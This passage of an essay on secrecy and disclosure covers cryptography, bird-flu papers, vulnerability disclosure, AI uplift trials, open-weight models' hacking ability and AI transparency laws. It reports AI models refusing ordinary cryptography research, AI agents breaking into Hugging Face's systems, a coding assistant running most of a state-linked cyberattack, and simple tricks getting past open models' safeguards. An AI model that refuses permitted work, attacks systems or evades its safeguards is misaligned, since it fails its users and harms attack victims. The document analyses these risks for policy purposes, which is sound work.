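Kantrowitz gave few examples, but one good one involves Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the United States. Inman had objected to open academic research on cryptography because he feared it would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that this assumed those countries' secret agencies would miss things that a handful of academics could find. If so, the NSA was probably missing things too.

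Secret agencies have a mixed record in research. In the 1970s the NSA knew a powerful way of attacking ciphers that academics did not publish until about 1990, so secrecy doesn't seem to have weakened its work. Britain's codebreakers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, in the early 1970s but did little with it. American academics reinvented it and published it in 1976, which made secure shopping on the internet possible. The British work was first-rate, but secrecy kept it from people who would have found a use for it.

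Kantrowitz is probably right about the direction of the effect but may be wrong that it keeps getting worse. Companies also develop products in secret for decades without obvious decline, perhaps because customers eventually stop buying bad ones. Secret weapons projects have no such customers, and neither do AI models that a company uses only for its own research.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US government had helped pay for both studies, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering them for publication.

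The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the drafts. In December the board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions but not the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to leave those details out if the government found a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them.

Nobody found a way to share the details with only qualified scientists. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in each country, and then trust all of them. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, a World Health Organization meeting, mostly of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

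The board met again in March to consider revised drafts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to six for publishing Fouchier's. Members reasoned that the new drafts made the danger look smaller, that the findings might help people who watch for new strains in the wild, and that there was still no system for sharing the details with a limited group. Michael Osterholm, who had voted no, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. Both papers were out by the end of June.

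As far as anyone knows, nobody has used either paper to cause harm. This is only weakly reassuring, because few people would ever try, and even if publication had created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic, most likely none would have occurred. Flu researchers have used the findings to judge how worrying a wild strain is, but critics doubt that surveillance is fast enough for this to bring much benefit.

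The case is better evidence about when to review research. Fouchier had described the results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen drafts, so by December the board was trying to contain information that had already spread. If an experiment is reviewed before anyone does it, far fewer people have to keep quiet. The US government later moved in that direction, pausing its funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and requiring a special review from 2017.

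Deciding who should do the reviewing is harder. The people who best understood the papers were flu researchers, who had an interest in publication, and biosecurity specialists, whose job is to look for risks. The 12-to-6 vote suggests that well-informed people reading the same drafts could reasonably disagree.

### From hiding flaws to publishing them

Computer security also began with an instinct to hide things and mostly gave it up. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the change to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, so that only the key needs to be secret. "Security by obscurity" is the opposite approach of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Hall and colleagues concede that obscurity helps a little, since an attacker has to spend time working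 the system out. But they argue that people who rely on it get a false sense of security and lose the outsiders who would have found the mistakes.

In the 1980s and 1990s, people who reported a flaw in a program to its maker often got no reply or a legal threat. Some responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once. This embarrassed the makers but also informed attackers before a fix existed. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

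Publication, or the threat of it, seems to make software makers fix flaws faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw had become public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. It reported that they took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero's figures had no comparison group, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the improvement.

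Publishing a software flaw can also lead to more attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were publicly disclosed. These attacks had typically gone on for about eight months before disclosure, and for as long as two and a half years. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

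So publishing a flaw shifts the harm from a few chosen targets mostly to people who are slow to update. The chosen targets may well include dissidents and journalists, because governments are among the main buyers of undisclosed flaws. Someone worried about concentrated power therefore has a reason to prefer disclosure even when it raises the total number of attacks. The study could only count flaws that eventually came to light, so it has no data on those that are still secret.

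The best-known case of an agency keeping a software flaw secret is the NSA's use of a weakness in Microsoft Windows, which former officials say lasted more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack program, and Microsoft released a repair in March 2017. The thieves published the program in April. In May somebody used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA's secrecy had kept Microsoft and its customers from learning of the flaw, but it had not stopped the thieves. The hospitals had also been slow to install the repair, which had been available for two months.

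How much of this experience applies to AI depends on what a company wants to hide. Kerckhoffs could accept the capture of a cipher system because the secret was in the key, which is short and easy to change. Model weights are different because a company can't recall a stolen copy. Misuse filters also differ from a good cipher, which withstands unlimited practice by an attacker. No AI filter is known to do so, and an attacker with an exact copy of one can practise on it until something gets through.

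Hall and colleagues point to other differences between AI and computer security. If a model can leak private information from its training data, it is unclear whether the person who discovers this should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes. Publishing the measure that a model is trained to improve can make that measure easier to game, and they found no equivalent problem in computer security. They also say that computer security has no counterpart to fears of an existential risk.

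The practice of inviting attacks carries over to AI much better. Software companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and the US standards agency, NIST, publishes candidate ciphers so that anyone can try to break them. Many AI developers' terms of service still forbid or discourage such testing, and Hall and colleagues report that some developers have told researchers to remove findings. A company can let outsiders attack its safeguards, and protect them from lawsuits when they succeed, without releasing its model weights.

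### Encryption that nobody can patch

Cryptographers adopted Kerckhoffs's rule so thoroughly that they trust a cipher only after years of public attempts to break it. AI models now contribute to those attempts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company first showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattices. Outsiders agreed that the work did not threaten cryptography in use. Anybody can now check the proofs or improve the attack.

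Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive about the weaknesses they announced on 5 December, which affect cryptography that people rely on now. They withheld both the methods and the names of the algorithms. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Programmers can't patch them, so people have to replace the algorithms in everything from web browsers to bank machines, which usually takes years.

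A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, who devised it for quantum computers, helps to show what secrecy can gain. People are in trouble if

x + y > z,

where x is how long their information must stay secret, y is how long they will take to switch to safe encryption, and z is how long it will be before an enemy can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, the hospital needs three years to switch, and an enemy will have the attack in five. Ten plus three is more than five, so the enemy will be able to read records that are still sensitive. Switching tomorrow would not fully solve the problem, because an enemy may already have copied encrypted records to read later. The NSA has warned that America's adversaries are doing this.

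Hiding the methods for breaking algorithms delays attackers, which is good for everyone. Hiding the names of the vulnerable algorithms may also delay attackers, since they don't know where to look, but it probably delays replacing those algorithms too. People who run computer systems have to decide what to replace first, and they can easily put off acting on a vague warning.

The gain in z may be short. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others can too. A source quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are of general ability, and a particular discovery could take much longer or happen sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of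 2027, while an executive order from June gives the most important US systems until 2030 or 2031 to do the same. If a rival needed nine months to find the same weaknesses, the two companies would be safe, but almost no one else would be.

The names may not be much of a secret anyway. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of algorithms the NSA told people to remove that the problem might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard much the same from a source he trusts. The companies or the government had also briefed the internet company Cloudflare, and its head advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other mainstay of web encryption, were affected. Spies can read these posts as easily as Flerov read the physics journals. Ordinary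 administrators are the most likely to miss them, and they also heard from a former NSA official that everyone was reading too much into the warnings.

Official statements did not help much. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" but also said, in a joint statement with two other bodies, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true if the danger is mainly to information that must stay private for years, but nobody explained this. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems.

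Telling the US government first is harder to assess. Somebody had to coordinate the warning, and the government has more reach than two companies. It also briefed at least one ally. The technical chief of Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a working attack would let it read other people's messages until the world has replaced the flawed cryptography. There is no public evidence that it is doing so, or that it knew of the weaknesses earlier. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information could tell.

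The US National Security Agency's record gives outsiders reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it used its secret knowledge of code-breaking methods to help strengthen an American encryption standard, but it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that it had deliberately weakened a later standard. At the time, outsiders could not tell whether the agency was strengthening or weakening the standards.

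The NSA has since gone beyond receiving reports. Reuters's sources said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for such work, limits on what customers can ask models to do, and a right to see important findings first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Sam Altman supports it and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

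Keeping the policy secret is much harder to defend than hiding the methods. Gutmann and Thompson would let a government keep the details of a discovery secret if citizens could judge the policy of doing so. Citizens could not judge this policy until anonymous sources revealed it, about two months after the first pause. Announcing that companies must report such attacks and wait before publishing them would have helped attackers little, and it would have let legislators debate the policy, including whether the agency that might exploit a weakness should decide how long it stays hidden.

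The pause may also weaken the defence. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, accepts in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the safety concerns are legitimate, but says that AI models have begun refusing to help with ordinary research that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic announced further restrictions while Grubbs was writing. If academics can't use the best tools, they will find fewer mistakes in the new standards that everyone is hurrying to adopt. Kantrowitz would have expected this harm, and would have expected the people imposing the restrictions to be slow to notice it.

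A better procedure might follow the example of the lattice papers, which Anthropic let outside cryptographers examine before publication. The cryptographers gave the public a clear verdict. A similar group could study the hidden attacks in confidence, say which algorithms people should replace first, and set a date for publishing the rest. Its members would also have to keep secrets, and they could be wrong or come under pressure, but they would not all work for the two companies or for an agency that breaks codes. Soghoian likewise wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

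The case is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether withholding the attack protected anyone. If a foreign laboratory publishes the same attack next spring, the delay will have mainly helped organisations that already knew they needed to act quickly.

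## Measured misuse of AI models

Whether hiding an attack on encryption protects anyone depends on how much an attacker would have gained by reading it, which nobody can measure while the method stays hidden. Researchers can come closer to measuring what an attacker would gain from an AI model by giving the model to some people and not others, then comparing how well they do the kind of work an attacker would have to learn.

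### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with AI models and the internet and the other with only the internet. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, which resembles part of a dangerous project. Judges who don't know which group each person was in score the results, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. The comparison group gets the internet because an attacker would have it too, and a model that only repeats what a search engine can find provides no uplift.

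In most of the 2024 trials, participants wrote plans. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans for biological attacks written with and without a model, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit. Those models are long out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4. People with the model averaged 63% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while people without it averaged 25%, though each group had only about ten members.

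*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested only tasks that people can do at a desk. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and some programming did longer coding tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

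Someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of practical ability in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI models. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

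The 77 people in the model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. The other 76 could search the web and read discussion forums, but couldn't post questions or message anyone. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks.

### Reading a null result

Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The researchers calculated that the true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that models had doubled a success rate of 6.6%.

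The tasks were also so hard that most people in both groups ran out of time, so completion rates don't capture any help they got along the way. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks suggested that a model makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised the pooled analysis after the trial ended, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it points to a modest benefit.

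Some of the problem lay in how people worked with the models. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with models came to think less of them, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped. In one task, people with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often got technical details wrong. Newer models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, and people get better at using them.

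The volunteers were also beginners, so the trial did not test the attackers of moderate ability who Shevlane and Dafoe thought would gain most. A trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step might get far more from a model than an undergraduate who needs help with every step.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give beginners a virologist's skills within two months. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people with some training. The difference between this trial and the desk-based ones also suggests that a lack of practical skill is still a real obstacle in biology.

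### Hacking tests without a comparison group

Computer crime has no equivalent obstacle, since a model can type the commands itself. That may be why randomised trials of hacking are hard to find. Researchers instead give a model a target and see how far it gets alone. None of the main cyber results of 2026 comes from comparing people with and without a model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from tasks a data analyst could manage to tasks that need ten years' experience. In the second, the model has to break into simulated company networks from start to finish. One of these attacks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.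 The network had no staff watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might well fail against a properly defended company.

These tests measure what a model can do, which is not quite the same as uplift. A beginner who can start the program and wait gains nearly everything the model can do, while a state hacking team that could already complete all 32 steps gains mainly speed and lower costs. The tests are therefore more informative about uplift for weak attackers than for strong ones, which is the reverse of the usual worry about biology.

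### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models let people misuse AI without having to get past a developer's filters or risk their accounts, so it matters how soon these models match the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score and counting back to the day a closed model on public sale first reached it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trailed closed ones in general ability on 3 December. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) had estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, slightly longer than the three months the same researchers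 had found the previous October.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, combined several tests into an index and placed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, an open model released in November matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model managed the hardest network.

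| Ability | Open model | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 when the weights came out, 3 by 3 December | Raschka |
| General, best American model | Ergo | About 6 | Raschka |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Attack on a whole simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Attacks on new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 | AISI |

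The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), independently reached the same figure, finding the model's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking had been six to ten months. Roughly five months is a fair summary for late 2026.

Most of these figures compare models that the public can use. The exception is AISI's latest figure, which used Mythos 5, a closed model to which Anthropic restricted access. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release, as Raschka notes, so open models probably lag further behind companies' best internal models. The public lag is more useful to defenders, though, because it is roughly how long they have between a capability going on sale with filters and anyone being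 able to download it without them.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made the model solely by training GLM-5.2 further, and it was good enough at exploiting software that the company delayed releasing the weights to test it for safety. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos Preview in April, but unlike Anthropic, Z.ai then released the weights.

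On 29 September Anthropic published its case against the release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, offered roughly this argument:

1. GLM-5.3 can build a complete working attack by itself, as Mythos Preview could.
2. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.
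3. So the release significantly increases what malicious people can do.

They accepted that defenders could benefit from the model too.

Other testers broadly support the claim about ability. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular, whose clients have included Anthropic and OpenAI, tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once and never completed the other ten, which was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

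Z.ai's own figures made GLM-5.3 look even stronger. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its score on the CyberGym test as 84.5%, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can find already known flaws. Months later, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on whole networks and called it the first open model to reach Mythos 5's level. A high score at finding flaws evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can complete an attack.

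The comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks, because someone who downloads GLM-5.3's weights can remove most of its protections. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse, but the model would be open to misuse even if these safeguards had withstood every one of Anthropic's tricks. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a recent preprint that found no tamper-proofing method for open models that withstands every attack. Anthropic's figures do show that misuse takes very little effort, which matters for lazy or unskilled attackers.

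Models other than GLM-5.3 also have weak refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task in AISI's tests, the testers could generally get it to comply by asking again.

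Z.ai replied that restricting such tools to a few companies leaves everyone else poorly defended. It wanted small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software to have them. The company said that GLM-5.3 and its partners had found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supports Z.ai's argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, their questions set off the security filters on closed models, so they used an open model instead. Filters that can't distinguish investigators from attackers hinder people who are already under attack.

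Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Dario Amodei favours more caution. Elizabeth Seger told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, though preventing it also depends on who has the computers.

If customers or legislators decide that open models are dangerous, Anthropic will be able to charge more for longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. Open models are also cheaper. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running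 an open model varies with who hosts it. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to bend regulation in its favour.

Anthropic's opponents have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Z.ai was promoting a product. Anthropic also has not asked for everything its interests might suggest. In July, it and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). It is sensible to rely on Anthropic's claims where others have checked them. Outsiders have checked the model's ability reasonably well, but nobody has published a count of the attacks it made possible.

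### What the release added

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to judge such cases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They measure an open model's marginal risk against closed models as well as existing technology such as web search. To estimate it, they ask six questions:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk already, without the open model?
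3. What defences already exist?
4. How much does the open model add?
5. How easily can people defend themselves against what it adds?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the answer assume?

They applied this to earlier studies of misuse and found that most skipped several of the questions, usually including the one about existing risk.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 helped depends on the attacker. State agencies and skilled criminals could already find flaws without it, so it probably added fairly little for them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models, and that the security company Aisle says its own system beats Mythos on several tests. Criminals who can run an attack but not write one had much more to gain from the release.

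That criminal could already download other models. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a real flaw into a working attack. CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3, an earlier open model. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different testers, but GLM-5.3's improvement over what was already available is closer to 22 points than to 54.

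Defences had also improved. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. But fixes protect only the people who install them, so a hospital that hasn't updated its computers gets no benefit from the head start. A moderately skilled criminal with a free model would look for that kind of target.

Attackers also gained partly by getting a capable model sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, criminals would have had something at least as good within a few months. Shevlane and Dafoe would object that Kimi's developer and every later one could use the same excuse. Marginal risk is a good way to judge one release but a poor way to judge a series, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

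On this evidence, Anthropic was right that the release gave some malicious people significantly better tools. Determining whether it also caused a major increase in attacks would require crime records.

### Records of real attacks

The best-documented cases involve closed models, because their developers can monitor how they are used. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including financial firms and government agencies. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but that the AI carried out 80–90% of the operation without direct human control. The case shows that closed models can be misused, but also that the company could trace the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims.

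In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported an attack that used an open-weight model. The malicious software prompted Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its next steps, and the team linked the software to Russian military intelligence with moderate confidence. Investigators could identify the model because the software sent its requests to a public hosting service. If the attackers had run their own copy, investigators would have had no such requests to find.

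In August 2026 the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't clearly count as misuse of an open-weight model, because an agent is a program that gives a model tools and tasks, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

Developers' threat reports have a similar limit. Amodei cites one that Anthropic published in September 2026 when he lists AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. Such a report can include failed attempts and early preparations, which victims never see, but only those the company detected on its own servers. When an attacker uses a downloaded model, investigators have only the traces left on the victim's machines, and these rarely show which model produced them.

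A hypothetical example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose 100 criminals use closed models and 300 use open ones. Developers catch 60% of the first group, and investigators identify the model used by 5% of the second. The public record will contain 60 cases with closed models and 15 with open ones, even though three times as many criminals used open models. Different numbers could make open models look worse than they are. We can't tell from published cases which kind of model people misuse more, so the shortage of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is little reassurance.

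Many people who use open models rent them from hosting companies instead of running them on their own machines, so these companies could improve the records of misuse by looking for it and publishing threat reports, as developers do. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what customers were sending through OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. Careful attackers would move to their own machines, as they already can, but careless ones commit much of the crime that police deal with.

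### Facts about AI that nobody has tested

Trials, hacking tests and threat reports measure what happens when people get a working model. Much of the argument about secrecy concerns information about models, such as what a hidden model can do, what went wrong with it, who decided to use it and how the company trained it. No published trial seems to have tested whether any of that information helps people do harm.

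The only evidence on training methods is one suggestive case. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months solely by training the existing model further. If it published its method, other groups might be able to improve any strong open model the same way, at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Publishing nearly all AI research would then be dangerous even if every company kept its newest weights private. But Z.ai is an expert developer with plenty of computers, and nobody has tested how far a less capable group would get with the same instructions.

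Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, which fits the fear that a company spurs on its rivals when it announces its capabilities. But Z.ai was already improving its models and had strong commercial reasons to continue, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's announcement changed what Z.ai did.

A trial of whether disclosure helps attackers would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could write realistic test results, incident reports and accounts of company decisions about an invented model, give them to half of a group of volunteers, and see whether that half did better than the rest at a simulated attack. Some documents would probably help, such as an incident report describing how a model had evaded its monitors. The name of the executive who approved a release seems unlikely to help, but a trial could include that too.

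## What AI companies disclose and what it has changed

Without trials like that, companies mostly judge for themselves which facts about a model would help an attacker. They have commercial reasons to keep many of the same facts private, and the law has only recently begun to limit their choice.

### What the public can learn

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest count of what AI companies publish. Academic researchers list 100 things a company could disclose about its main model, such as the sources of its training data or the rules its users must follow, and award a point for each one disclosed. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had dropped to about 41.

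Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. The researchers revised their questions in 2025 and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. They also had to gather information on six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 they relied on reports that the companies submitted. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

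Companies say least about their training data, their computing power, and what people do with their models after release. They publish many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which can presumably insist on knowing what they are buying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 for their open-weight models, so releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else.

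The index gives every item the same weight, so a company can score as many points for disclosing its energy use as for letting outsiders test its model for dangers. A higher average score would not necessarily make concentrated power easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on safety instead. It ranked Anthropic first, partly for being relatively transparent, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

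### What the law requires

Three laws now cover the developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 | The underlying duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
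| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report when a new model comes out | Much the same as in California | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help reduce serious risks |
| What officials get | Reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of incidents within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports, and reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days |
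| What companies may keep from the public | Trade secrets, and details that could harm security or public safety | Much the same as in California | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that removes information from a document it publishes under SB 53 must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it. Companies send their confidential reports to California's emergency services office, and the public can't obtain them through the state's public records law. From 2027, though, the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

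The evidence from Brazil suggested that penalties matter as much as publication. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so California's $1 million fine is unlikely to deter it much. The maximum European fine for the same company would be nearly $2 billion.

The state laws may also not last in their present form. In October, The Next Web reported on a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

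The larger gap in these rules concerns internal deployment. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others, so a company can use a model internally for months without telling the public. The EU code calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build or test other models. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither set of rules specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

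### How far ahead the internal models are

The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, obtained scores for Anthropic's unreleased models on an index that combines many tests into one number, and plotted them alongside those of the models on sale. It dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

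In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the average gap between internal and public models. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton subtracted the best public model's score from the best internal model's, then averaged the differences. For Anthropic, the average gap was about five points, or 5.4 counting the period when customers lost access to Fable.

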